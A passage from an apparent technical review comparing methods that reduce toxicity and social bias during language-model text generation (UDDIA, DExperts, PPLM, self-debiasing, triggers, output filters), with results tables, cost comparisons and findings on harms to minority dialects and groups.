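| Top 3 layers | 5.24 | 2.05 | 11.80 | 11.49 |
| Some bias terms in every layer | 2.50 | 4.37 | 13.28 | 13.04 |
| Without the context term | 4.93 | 1.36 | 12.22 | 12.75 |

Removing the context term made all four measures worse, so the term appears to help despite the odd behaviour of its formula. It may help because the averaged embeddings give a steadier signal than single tokens, but the experiment can't show this. The evidence is also not very strong, because removing the term raised the Hellinger distance by only 3.3, and the full method's distance had a standard deviation of 2.4 across five runs.

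Tuning more layers generally reduced bias further, though tuning only the top six layers worked best on sentiment. In the fifth row, the researchers tuned only two kinds of bias terms in each layer. They write that this made the text more fluent, but its perplexity was higher than the full method's.

The benefit also varied with the length of the text. Yang and colleagues combined the gaps in regard, sentiment and toxicity into one figure for global bias:

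| Maximum length | Plain GPT-2 | UDDIA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3.25 | 2.98 | 8% |
| 30 tokens | 3.74 | 2.13 | 43% |
| 40 tokens | 2.48 | 2.21 | 11% |
| 50 tokens | 3.16 | 1.97 | 38% |

UDDIA had less bias than plain GPT-2 at every length, but the size of the reduction followed no clear pattern. Plain GPT-2's bias also rose and fell across lengths, so much of the variation is probably noise. The main experiments used 30 tokens, where the reduction happened to be largest.

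UDDIA reduced bias less in larger versions of GPT-2, and the researchers left open whether it would work on a model the size of GPT-3. Every update also needs access to the model's weights, as a trigger search does.

### When gender and toxicity depend on each other

Yang and colleagues designed UDDIA to handle toxicity and bias together because they found that detoxifying a model can make it more biased. The combined version sums the two losses, weighting the gender loss by 0.05. Their Theorem 1 justifies the sum by showing that if the attributes are independent, the mutual information between a token and all of them equals the sum of the token's mutual information with each one.

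The paper concedes that the assumption is doubtful. Gender ought to be independent of profession or toxicity, but it isn't in the text that language models learn from. The proof also requires the attributes to be independent once the token is known. "Hysterical" is often a compliment for a male comedian and an insult for a woman in an argument. Even if the word were equally common for both, its toxicity would depend on whom it describes.

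Suppose "hysterical" is toxic in 80% of its uses about women and 20% of its uses about men. Given only the word, a gender classifier would rate it neutral and a toxicity classifier would give it a 50% probability of being toxic. Neither loss would reflect that the insults fall mostly on women, a harm that is both toxic and biased. In practice, the toxicity classifier also uses the context and might detect some of these cases.

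The paper derives a correction for two dependent attributes $a_i$ and $a_j$, which adds the term

$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_{a_j}p(a_j\mid x)\,\mathrm{KL}\left[p(a_i\mid a_j,x)\,\|\,p(a_i\mid x)\right]$$

In the example, this correction would give "hysterical" an extra penalty of 0.19. It requires another classifier to estimate how toxic a word is when it refers to a particular group. Yang and colleagues considered the existing results satisfactory and didn't test it.

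## Quality, speed and memory compared

PPLM computes ten gradients for every token, whereas a word filter only edits a row of logits. Most other methods need an amount of computation between these two, and several do much of it before anyone uses the model. In the table, a pass is one run of the main model unless the entry names another model. The last column shows what a developer must be able to read or change during generation.

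| Method | Preparation | Extra passes per token | Extra models in memory | Access during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | A word list | None | None | Logits |
| Vocabulary shift | Training one score per token | None | None | Logits |
| DISC | A word list | None, but may write the whole text several times | None | Logits |
| SalienSimTop-k | Labelled replies for each kind of harm | One after each step back | None | Logits, embeddings |
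| Gender reranking | Lists of gendered forms | A second beam search | A tool that matches pronouns to people | Logits |
| Adversarial trigger | Hours of search with gradients | None | None | The prompt |
| Contrastive prefixes | Training with gradients | None | None | The cache |
| Opposite Prompt Optimization | Minutes of training with gradients | One | None, but a second cache | Input embeddings, logits |
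| TIDE | None | 9 or 17 whole continuations per round | A toxicity scorer | Input embeddings |
| Self-debiasing | One sentence per attribute | One per attribute | None, but one cache per attribute | Logits |
| Toxification reversal | Two announcements | Two | None | Attention heads |
| DSCD | Finding the toxic layer | None | None | Every layer's output |
| A-INLP | 12 minutes, plus labelled sentences | None | None | Last hidden state |
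| SASA | One run over two million comments | One, over a batch of candidates | None | Hidden states |
| GeDi | Training a helper | Two by the helper | One helper | Logits |
| DExperts | 3 to 16 hours of training | One by each helper | Two helpers | Logits |
| Dead-end rectification | Training a risk model | One by the risk model | One small model | Token probabilities |
| Value filter | Training on labelled answers | Up to 40 checks by a small network | One small network | Hidden states |
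| PPLM | Training a tiny classifier | Ten backward, at least ten forward | The classifier | Cache, gradients |
| UDDIA for bias | Seed words | One backward and one forward per update | None | Weights, gradients |
| UDDIA for toxicity | PPLM's classifier | One backward and one forward, for up to six attempts | The classifier | Weights, gradients |

Waiting time doesn't depend only on the number of passes. A helper model may be much smaller than the main model. A graphics card can process self-debiasing's two texts at the same time, but PPLM's updates have to run one after another.

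Even a fast method can't be used if it needs access to parts of a model that users can't reach. Pan and colleagues point out that methods that intervene during decoding often need access to a model's internals, so they don't work with many commercial models. Prompt changes work with almost any model, but a long prompt takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

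### Four debiasing methods on the smallest GPT-2

Yang and colleagues compared triggers, self-debiasing, A-INLP and UDDIA on gender bias. They generated 100 texts from each of 20 simple prompts, such as "The woman had a job as", and 10 texts from each of 1,000 prompts based on Wikipedia sentences, which were more varied. The table averages the results from the two sets. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a sensible completion above an irrelevant one, so guessing would give 50.

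| Method | Regard gap | Sentiment gap | Hellinger distance × 100 | Perplexity | Language score | Seconds per 100 tokens | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 3.74 | 2.84 | 15.24 | 11.35 | 68.9 | 1.34 | 1.93 GiB |
| Trigger | 3.01 | 2.71 | 20.99 | 10.63 | 64.8 | 2.68 | 2.13 GiB |
| Self-debiasing | 2.86 | 2.26 | 21.22 | 18.60 | 49.2 | 1.35 | 2.18 GiB |
| A-INLP | 3.61 | 1.77 | 16.16 | 18.40 | 68.7 | 1.78 | 2.09 GiB |
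| UDDIA | 2.28 | 1.45 | 10.89 | 12.66 | 71.8 | 1.56 | 2.45 GiB |

UDDIA narrowed the regard and sentiment gaps the most, and only UDDIA lowered the Hellinger distance. It used 27% more memory than plain GPT-2 and took 16% longer. The slowdown is much smaller than when UDDIA reduces toxicity, because when reducing bias it updates the model only at some tokens and uses a classifier built from word embeddings.

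A-INLP's average Hellinger distance is misleading because the distance fell from 16.1 to 9.1 on the simple prompts but rose from 14.3 to 23.2 on the varied ones. This fits the earlier finding that A-INLP's classifier worked on short templates but failed on natural sentences.

Some of the differences in regard may be noise. On the simple prompts, the trigger narrowed the gap from 5.57 to 4.12, but both figures had a standard deviation of about 1.2 over five runs. UDDIA's result of 3.54 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

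The ranking also changes with the type of bias. On simple prompts about race, the trigger cut the regard gap from 15.4 to 7.2, while UDDIA cut it only to 12.1 and self-debiasing widened it to 16.2. The trigger also narrowed the gap most on the varied prompts, from 10.9 to 5.4.

### Fluency by perplexity and by human judgement

The trigger had the lowest perplexity in the gender test, but its published samples show the same change of subject as those from triggers in earlier experiments. The woman "was thought of" as having a high-quality urine sample, and the man worked as a lab technician. Medical prose like this is predictable, so its perplexity is low even though it no longer fits the prompt.

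Yang and colleagues combined perplexity and the language score into one quality figure, which put A-INLP slightly ahead of the trigger. They also had three people rate 200 texts from each of three models on scales from 1 to 5. Average fluency was 4.03 for plain GPT-2, 3.82 for UDDIA and 2.03 for A-INLP. One A-INLP sample kept repeating "highly intelligent". A-INLP's language score had hardly changed, because that test only compares the probabilities of existing sentences and doesn't have the model generate text.

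The raters also scored bias from 1 (most anti-stereotypical) to 5 (most stereotypical), so a neutral text should get about 3. Plain GPT-2 averaged 3.60, A-INLP 3.04 and UDDIA 2.88. If 3 is neutral, A-INLP and UDDIA both came very close to it, and the difference between them doesn't favour UDDIA, although Yang and colleagues treat the lowest score as the best.

In another test of quality, the researchers measured the perplexity of each modified model on existing Wikipedia text:

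| Model | Method | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2 | None | 39.8 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | Trigger | 40.5 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | UDDIA for bias | 1,963 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | A-INLP, $\alpha=0.6$ | 3,622 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | A-INLP, automatic $\alpha$ | 117,000,000 |
| GPT-2 Large | None | 22.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | Trigger | 26.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | UDDIA for toxicity | 1,580 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts | 45,707 |

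A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000, so by this measure DExperts is hardly better than random guessing. Yet people found its output almost as fluent as plain GPT-2's. Both results are possible because perplexity on existing text rises sharply when a model gives some words a very low probability. A model that gave half the words in an article a probability of 50% and the other half one in a billion would have a perplexity of about 45,000, but it could still write fluently by choosing words to which it gives a high probability.

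The Wikipedia test therefore matters most to a developer who wants to use the modified model's probabilities, for example to rank texts that someone else wrote. A trigger interferes least with that use.

### Detoxifying GPT-2 Large

Yang and colleagues tested toxicity on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as the DExperts paper, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. They took the toxicity and perplexity figures for the other methods from that paper instead of rerunning the tests. The comparison with UDDIA is therefore fair only if the Perspective API scored text the same way both times.

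| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per token | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.03 | 4.46 GiB |
| PPLM, on a tenth of the prompts | 51.8% | 32.6 | 1.40 | 5.59 GiB |
| Training on clean text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.03 | 4.46 GiB |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.03 | 5.32 GiB |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.10 | 11.53 GiB |
| UDDIA, perplexity threshold 40 | 17.2% | 26.9 | 0.59 | 5.36 GiB |
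| UDDIA, perplexity threshold 30 | 18.9% | 22.6 | 0.70 | 5.36 GiB |

At these speeds, a 200-token answer would take 6 seconds with plain GPT-2 Large, 20 with DExperts, 140 with UDDIA at the lower threshold and 280 with PPLM. Generating the 5 million tokens for the full test on one graphics card, one text at a time, would take less than two days with the plain model and 81 days with PPLM, so it makes sense to test PPLM on fewer prompts.

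PPLM hardly reduced toxicity here, although it had the lowest scores in the experiment by Gehman and colleagues, where it drew fewer samples from a narrower range of tokens.

DExperts' time of 0.10 seconds is about what three models of equal size should take when run one after another. GeDi's time is harder to explain, because GeDi also runs a helper at every token but apparently takes no longer than plain GPT-2. Rounding to two decimals could hide part of the difference, and GeDi's software may be faster.

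DExperts' large memory requirement comes mostly from the choice of helpers. The figures in the table are for two helpers as large as the main model. At four bytes per parameter, they take up 5.8 of the additional 7.1 GiB. The two smallest helpers that Liu and colleagues tested would need only 0.9 GiB. They removed slightly more toxicity than the large ones, but perplexity was somewhat higher.

DExperts takes longer to prepare than UDDIA but generates text faster. Training its large helpers took about 16 hours, and it saves 0.6 seconds per token compared with UDDIA at the lower threshold. Ignoring differences in hardware, it makes up for the training time after about 96,000 tokens, or 4,800 continuations. UDDIA would make more sense for a short experiment, or on a GPU without enough memory for DExperts' two helpers.

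The time UDDIA takes also depends on the prompt, because it restarts generation when a text has high perplexity. In another test, UDDIA took 0.74 seconds per token after prompts in standard American English and 1.12 seconds after matching prompts in African American English. DExperts took 0.10 seconds per token for both.

Three people again rated 200 texts per method. On a scale from 1 (least toxic) to 5 (most toxic), plain GPT-2 scored 1.66, DExperts 1.25 and UDDIA 1.20. Their fluency scores were 3.86, 3.71 and 3.77 respectively. The raters saw no clear difference between DExperts and UDDIA, even though DExperts had the lower toxicity probability. As in the human comparison by Liu and colleagues, a small random sample contains few of the worst cases that determine toxicity probability.

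### Debiasing and detoxifying methods on the same prompts

Yang and colleagues also tested methods from both groups on 175 prompts that contain a gendered word, each paired with a version for the other gender. All methods ran on GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Avg. max. toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds per token | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 62.8% | 24.6 | 0.05 | 4.50 GiB |
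| Trigger | 40.9% | 47.5% | 33.1 | 0.10 | 4.73 GiB |
| Self-debiasing | 60.0% | 57.3% | 28.1 | 0.05 | 4.82 GiB |
| A-INLP | 36.0% | 43.3% | 87.0 | 0.06 | 4.69 GiB |
| UDDIA for bias | 40.0% | 44.8% | 22.7 | 0.04 | 5.29 GiB |
| Training on clean text | 52.6% | 51.5% | 32.6 | 0.03 | 4.46 GiB |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 62.2% | 35.0 | 1.40 | 5.59 GiB |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 37.2% | 30.8 | 0.10 | 11.53 GiB |
| UDDIA for toxicity | 28.3% | 40.5% | 22.8 | 0.70 | 5.36 GiB |
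| UDDIA for both | 10.0% | 30.8% | 22.7 | 0.70 | 5.55 GiB |

All four debiasing methods also reduced toxicity, and three of them (the trigger, A-INLP and UDDIA for bias) reduced it more than training on clean text did. A-INLP's text had a perplexity of 87, so its low toxicity may be partly due to incoherence. Self-debiasing reduced toxicity least, probably because its announcement described gender discrimination instead of toxicity.

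The combined version of UDDIA had the lowest toxicity. On the 10,000 non-toxic prompts, its toxicity probability was 6.5%, compared with 18.9% for UDDIA aimed at toxicity alone. It isn't obvious why adding a gender loss lowers toxicity so much. Toxic text often concerns women or men as a group, so discouraging gendered words may prevent some of it. The gender loss may also just make each update stronger, which the researchers could have checked by raising the step size without it.

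The times in this table don't all seem to come from the same measurements. The table lists 0.03 seconds for GPT-2 Large retrained on clean text and 0.05 for the plain model, but retraining leaves the architecture unchanged, so it can't make the model faster. The rows for training on clean text, PPLM and DExperts have exactly the same times and memory figures as in the detoxification test. The right baseline for these rows is probably 0.03 seconds, and for the debiasing methods 0.05 seconds.

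### Prompting, self-debiasing and triggers at two model sizes

Esiobu and colleagues tested self-debiasing, triggers and prompting on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested prompting and self-debiasing on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot with 175 billion parameters, but left out triggers because the search would have taken too much compute.

Prompting here means putting an instruction to avoid bias and toxicity before the text. The researchers wrote a few instructions by hand and had an OpenAI model suggest revisions. They kept the five that led to the least harmful text and repeated the process ten times. Unlike a trigger search, this method needs no gradients.

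They used six sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains sentences GPT-3 wrote about minority groups. AdvPromptSet contains comments that mention such groups alongside words associated with toxicity or bias. HolisticBiasR combines regard templates with hundreds of descriptions of people. The table's first four columns of figures show the percentage of continuations that were toxic, and the last two show the percentage with negative regard. These are percentages of all continuations, so they are much lower than toxicity probabilities based on 25 samples.

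| Model and method | RealToxicityPrompts | BOLD | ToxiGen | AdvPromptSet | Regard templates | HolisticBiasR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.66 | 0.35 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| + prompting | 2.15 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| + self-debiasing | 0.59 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 18.5 | 13.9 |
| + trigger | 1.52 | 0.46 | 17.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 | 20.1 |
| BlenderBot 3 | 2.18 | 0.57 | 19.3 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 29.7 |
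| + prompting | 1.66 | 0.40 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| + self-debiasing | 2.82 | 1.60 | 17.9 | 26.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

Self-debiasing worked best on GPT-2 XL, reducing the rates by 46% on average. Prompting worked best on BlenderBot 3, reducing them by 28% on average. The trigger lowered the rate on three of the six sets and raised it on the others, as did self-debiasing on BlenderBot 3.

Esiobu and colleagues suggest that large models are better at following instructions but harder to steer by reweighting tokens. The first claim is plausible, but the second is surprising because Schick and colleagues had found that larger models recognised toxic text better, which should help self-debiasing.

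The sampling settings may explain part of the difference. The researchers sampled GPT-2 XL at temperature 0.7 with a top-k limit of 40, and BlenderBot 3 at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling. If the software applies the penalty before the temperature, a penalty that divides a word's odds by 10 at temperature 1 divides them by about 27 at 0.7. The two models also differ in their training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of model size.

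Results were less favourable on the researchers' bias measure, the percentage of groups whose rate of harmful text may exceed the background rate. On HolisticBiasR, it was 66.8% for plain GPT-2 XL, 69.0% with prompting, 64.0% with self-debiasing and 61.1% with the trigger. For BlenderBot 3, prompting lowered it from 79.2% to 72.1%, but self-debiasing raised it to 94.8%.

The paper's summaries of these results conflict. The main text says self-debiasing reduces bias in GPT-2 XL on every set, but the appendix reports no significant effect. The published figures fall on four sets and stay at 66.7% on the regard templates. Those templates cover only six groups, so a single group accounts for 17 percentage points and small changes there mean little.

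The next table shows speed, memory use and human judgements. People rated at least 500 texts per model for coherence and toxicity, and at least 540 for regard. The memory figure for BlenderBot 3 appears to be per card, since the model ran on 16 cards.

| Model and method | Perplexity | Milliseconds per token | GPU memory | Coherent | Toxic | Negative regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.26 | 3.67 | 7.99 GB | 25% | 20% | 22% |
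| + prompting | 9.50 | 3.60 | 7.97 GB | 26% | 22% | 16% |
| + self-debiasing | 9.27 | 3.69 | 7.96 GB | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| + trigger | 9.92 | 3.65 | 7.99 GB | 26% | 20% | 15% |
| BlenderBot 3 | 11.0 | 19.2 | 23.1 GB | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| + prompting | 14.4 | 28.2 | 23.1 GB | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| + self-debiasing | 12.5 | 24.3 | 23.2 GB | 26% | 23% | 20% |

The human ratings confirm the reductions in negative regard, except for self-debiasing on BlenderBot 3, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. They don't confirm the reductions in toxicity. By the classifier's measure, self-debiasing nearly halved GPT-2 XL's toxicity on ToxiGen prompts, but the share of texts that people called toxic fell only from 20% to 19%. With 500 texts per model, differences of up to about five percentage points could be due to chance.

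Neither this study nor the one by Yang and colleagues includes a word filter, the method that needs the least computation. Gehman and colleagues found that a filter removed little toxicity, but Schick and colleagues found that one did about as well as the weakest setting of self-debiasing.

### Whether triggers slow generation

The two studies disagree about the speed of triggers. Yang and colleagues found that a trigger doubled the time per token and attributed this to the longer text. Esiobu and colleagues found almost no difference (3.65 versus 3.67 milliseconds per token). Neither description of the experiments gives the trigger's length or mentions whether the software used a cache.

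A few extra tokens can't explain a doubling of the time. With a cache, the model reads the trigger only once, but without one it would process the trigger again at every step. In the earlier example of a 10-token prompt and a 20-token continuation, a six-token trigger would then raise the number of token positions by 31%, from 390 to 510. Doubling that number would take a trigger of about 20 tokens. Even then the time would probably not double, because a graphics card processes the positions in parallel and takes hardly longer for 40 than for 20.

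The memory figures also suggest another difference, most likely that the trigger ran in different software from the plain model. The trigger increased the smallest GPT-2's memory use by 0.20 GiB. This model's cache takes about 74 kilobytes per token at four bytes per number, so the increase would correspond to about 2,900 tokens, nearly three times as many as GPT-2 can read at once. Software that runs the model twice for each token would be consistent with an exact doubling, but the published details aren't enough to check this.

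The studies also measured speed under different conditions. Yang and colleagues generated one text at a time, with at most 30 tokens. Esiobu and colleagues generated 16 texts at once, with up to 200 tokens each, and divided the total time by the number of tokens. This explains how GPT-2 XL can appear faster than a model a twelfth of its size, which took 13.4 milliseconds per token. If their count includes all 16 texts, each text would gain a new token only every 59 milliseconds.

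Reading a trigger or an instruction also adds less time per token when the text is longer. Suppose reading the prompt takes as long as writing 10 tokens. A 100-token answer then takes 1.1 times as long per token as writing alone, and a 20-token answer takes 1.5 times as long. BlenderBot 3 wrote shorter texts with prompting and self-debiasing, and Esiobu and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the increases of 47% and 27% in its time per token.

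Both studies found that self-debiasing added almost no time with GPT-2. This is plausible when a GPU has spare capacity, because it can process the two versions of the text in parallel. On a server already busy with other users' requests, processing the second version would leave less capacity for those requests.

But the time and memory figures that Esiobu and colleagues report for self-debiasing may not reflect the batch size of 16 they describe for the timing test. In the bias tests, they ran self-debiasing one text at a time because it was hard to parallelise. With 16 texts of 200 tokens, a second cache for GPT-2 XL should take up about 1 GB even at two bytes per number, yet their table shows a slight decrease in memory.

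The arithmetic supports Esiobu and colleagues on triggers, since a short trigger should add almost no time per token once someone has found it. However, Yang and colleagues report that the search took several hours and that the results didn't generalize well across prompts. Timing the same trigger in the same software, with and without a cache, would settle the question of speed.

### Costs and benefits with instruction-tuned models

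GPT-2 and BlenderBot 3 are old models, and neither study covers models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The more recent tests compare fewer kinds of methods. The comparison of the value filter with CARDS, ARGS and controlled decoding on Mistral 7B Instruct is one of the better controlled, because it used the same prompts and the same judge for every method. But all of these methods rectify the distribution, so the results don't show whether a word filter or a trigger would have been enough.

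Prompting has become a stronger competitor since GPT-2. Pan and colleagues cite URIAL, which puts one system prompt and three examples before a request. With it, models without safety training performed about as well as models that developers had trained further. A prompt like this needs no second model or access to logits, and a server can store its keys and values and reuse them for every request.

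The benefit of a more compute-intensive method also depends on how well a prompt already works. Opposite Prompt Optimization needs a second pass for every token. It raised the share of harmless answers by about 42 percentage points over a handwritten safe prompt on an uncensored Llama 2, but by less than five on Mistral 7B Instruct.

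## Effects on minority groups and the limits of toxicity scores

Classifiers produced most of the toxicity scores in these comparisons, and most detoxification methods use a classifier or labelled comments to determine what to suppress. If these sources associate a dialect or mentions of a minority with abuse, a method can improve its score by producing less text in that dialect or about that minority. Two studies from 2021 looked for this effect.

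### Filtering finished texts

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested a simple method that the TIDE comparison left out, which is to generate a new continuation whenever one looks toxic. A classifier scores each finished continuation, and the software returns the first one that scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if four in a row fail. The classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a Jigsaw dataset. The researchers used the Perspective API only for the evaluation, so that they didn't evaluate the filter with its own scores.

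They applied the filter to a model with 1.4 billion parameters and compared the filter with PPLM. They also trained a new model from scratch after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.05, which left 22% of the training data.

| Method | Avg. max. toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability: no prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.47 | 16% | 87% | 44% |
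| Output filter | 0.25 | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM, on a tenth of the prompts | 0.37 | 5% | 76% | 25% |
| Filtered training data | 0.33 | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| All three | 0.18 | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than PPLM in every column, and it generates at most four texts for each one it returns. It was weakest on toxic prompts, where four attempts were often not enough.

### High scores when toxicity is rare

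People then rated 300 texts per method. Their toxicity ratings fell along with the scores from the Perspective classifier, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75, the human ratings differed from the classifier's, and the gap grew as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest measures, human raters judged most of the texts that Perspective rated as very likely toxic not to be toxic.

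A change in base rates could produce this result even if the classifier stayed equally accurate, because the more toxic text a method removes, the less likely it is that a high-scoring text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. In such a set, a text scoring 0.75 would have a 75% chance of being toxic. If only 20% of a model's texts are toxic, that chance falls to 43%, and if only 1% are toxic, it falls to 3%.

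The false alarms followed a pattern. Among texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of those scoring above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Some other errors probably come from the test itself, which cuts every text after 20 tokens. This can split a word and leave "ass" at the end, which the classifier may react to.

Welbl and colleagues concluded that lowering the automatic toxicity score further might not make text less toxic to human readers. A toxicity probability of 1% is therefore not clearly better than one of 5%.

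### Text by and about minority groups

Welbl and colleagues also used loss, the logarithm of perplexity, to measure how well the models trained on filtered data predicted existing text. The plain model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both, but more for actresses. It also raised the loss more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the plain model had predicted them best.

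The dialect comparison used tweets in African American English and in White-aligned English, meaning wording typical of White users. The plain model already had a higher loss on the African American English tweets (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on the White-aligned tweets (4.77, a perplexity of about 118). Filtering the training data widened this gap.

When tweets served as prompts, filtering reduced the toxicity probability from 72% to 22% for African American English and from 59% to 14% for White-aligned English. The classifier's scores remained higher for African American English, but human raters found no clear difference. On average, they judged 11% and 10% of the plain model's continuations toxic, respectively, and 2% and 4% after filtering, with standard errors of 2 to 4 percentage points.

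These losses come from filtering the training data, which isn't constrained decoding. For a version of the output filter, the loss rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 on text about every group. That looks reassuring, but Welbl and colleagues proved that loss can hardly detect bias in an output filter. Suppose a filter accepts a text $x$ of $n$ tokens with probability $a(x)$, which is never below $\varepsilon$. The text's new probability is $p(x)\,a(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the average acceptance rate. Since $Z$ can't exceed 1, the new probability is at least $\varepsilon\,p(x)$, and the loss per token rises by at most

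$$\frac1n\ln\frac1\varepsilon$$

If a filter rejected 99% of all texts about actresses and nothing else, the model would almost never write about actresses. Yet the loss on a text of 100 tokens would rise by no more than 0.046, which raises perplexity by less than 5%.

### African American English under four methods

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested decoding methods more directly. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: PPLM, GeDi, an output filter that keeps the least toxic of ten texts, and further training on non-toxic comments. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English, on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and on 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They didn't measure perplexity for the output filter because it doesn't change the model's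 own probabilities.

The other three methods raised perplexity on all the tweets, but most on tweets in African American English and tweets with identity words. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 for White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets with identity words. With GeDi, the gap between African American English and White-aligned English depended on the strength $\omega$. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English with plain GPT-2, and almost 400 times as high under strong detoxification.

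That ratio overstates the damage to the text the model generates, as perplexity on Wikipedia text did for DExperts. GeDi's default setting of $\omega=30$ gave almost infinite perplexities, so Xu and colleagues used $\omega=0.3$ for the main perplexity comparison.

Their human evaluation is better evidence. Crowdworkers saw the first half of a tweet and two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose the better one. On White-aligned prompts, detoxification made most continuations less fluent, and GeDi's continuations strayed from the topic. On African American English prompts, the detoxified models did worse on topic, fluency and style. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic only half as often as on White-aligned prompts. One tweet described confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the White-aligned version with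 "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African American English original with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

With only 50 prompts per dialect, small differences between methods could be due to chance. But each method was compared with plain GPT-2 on the same prompt, so GPT-2's own trouble with the dialect can't explain the whole result.

### Why the methods learn the wrong lesson

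Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, in which toxic labels correlate with features that aren't themselves toxic. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often among the toxic examples. Annotators who don't know African American English may also mistake harmless phrases for abuse.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises work from 2019 in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as others. It also covers a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

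Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts, but it illustrates how such a link would affect generation. Suppose "gay" is five times as likely under the anti-expert as under the expert, because many toxic comments use it as an insult. With $\alpha=2$, DExperts divides the word's odds by 25. Both models see the context, so the ratio should be smaller in a friendly sentence, but only if the training comments included enough friendly uses of the word.

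Xu and colleagues didn't retrain the methods on corrected labels, so their experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the damage. Part of it may come from the difference between the online comments the methods learned from and the tweets they were tested on. Xu and colleagues expected triggers to have the same problem but didn't test them. Methods that don't use a toxicity dataset aren't necessarily safe either. A word list blocks innocent uses of its words, and in tests by Esiobu and colleagues, self-debiasing raised the share of groups with elevated rates of harmful text in BlenderBot 3.

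People who speak African American English may have to switch to another dialect to get a sensible answer from a detoxified model. Xu and colleagues also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Whether joint correction closes the gap

Yang and colleagues built UDDIA partly in response to these findings. In their test with 175 gendered prompts, they also compared the perplexity of continuations for the original and gender-swapped prompts. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the gap divided by each method's average perplexity.

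| Method | Perplexity gap | Gap relative to perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 Large | 5.50 | 22% |
| Trigger | 5.29 | 16% |
| Self-debiasing | 4.36 | 15% |
| A-INLP | 25.14 | 29% |
| Training on clean text | 6.35 | 19% |
| PPLM | 10.46 | 30% |
| DExperts | 6.26 | 20% |
| UDDIA for bias | 3.41 | 15% |
| UDDIA for toxicity | 2.84 | 12% |
| UDDIA for both | 3.10 | 14% |

Yang and colleagues take the larger perplexity gaps between groups under PPLM, DExperts and further training as confirmation that detoxification worsens bias. This seems right for PPLM. But DExperts and further training raised perplexity for all groups, and relative to that higher perplexity, their gaps are slightly smaller than plain GPT-2's.

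The joint version of UDDIA cut the perplexity gap by 44%, but the toxicity-only version cut it further, so the gender loss can't be what narrowed it. Replay is a likelier explanation, at least in part, because it rejects texts with high perplexity whichever gender they are about. The gender loss does seem to have helped with toxicity and regard. The joint version narrowed the difference in toxicity between the two sets from 20.6 to 15.4 points and the difference in regard from 0.81 to 0.24, whereas the toxicity-only version widened the difference in regard to 1.14.

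Welbl, Xu and their colleagues questioned whether a detoxified model can still handle text by and about minorities. Joint correction reduces several measures of gender bias but doesn't answer that objection. Yang and colleagues measured the fluency of new text about men and women, and acknowledge that their work treats gender as binary and covers only three racial groups. UDDIA takes its toxicity classifier from PPLM, so it inherits whatever that classifier learned from the labelled comments.

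Replay could even add a bias of its own. It scores text by its perplexity under the original GPT-2, which assigns higher perplexity to African American English, so it should reject fluent text in that dialect more often.

### Scores from different years

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective's classifier repeatedly, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell 46% (the paper says 49%), from 21,744 to 11,676. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 full sentences with scores above 0.75, but only 5,228 sentences now scored that high.

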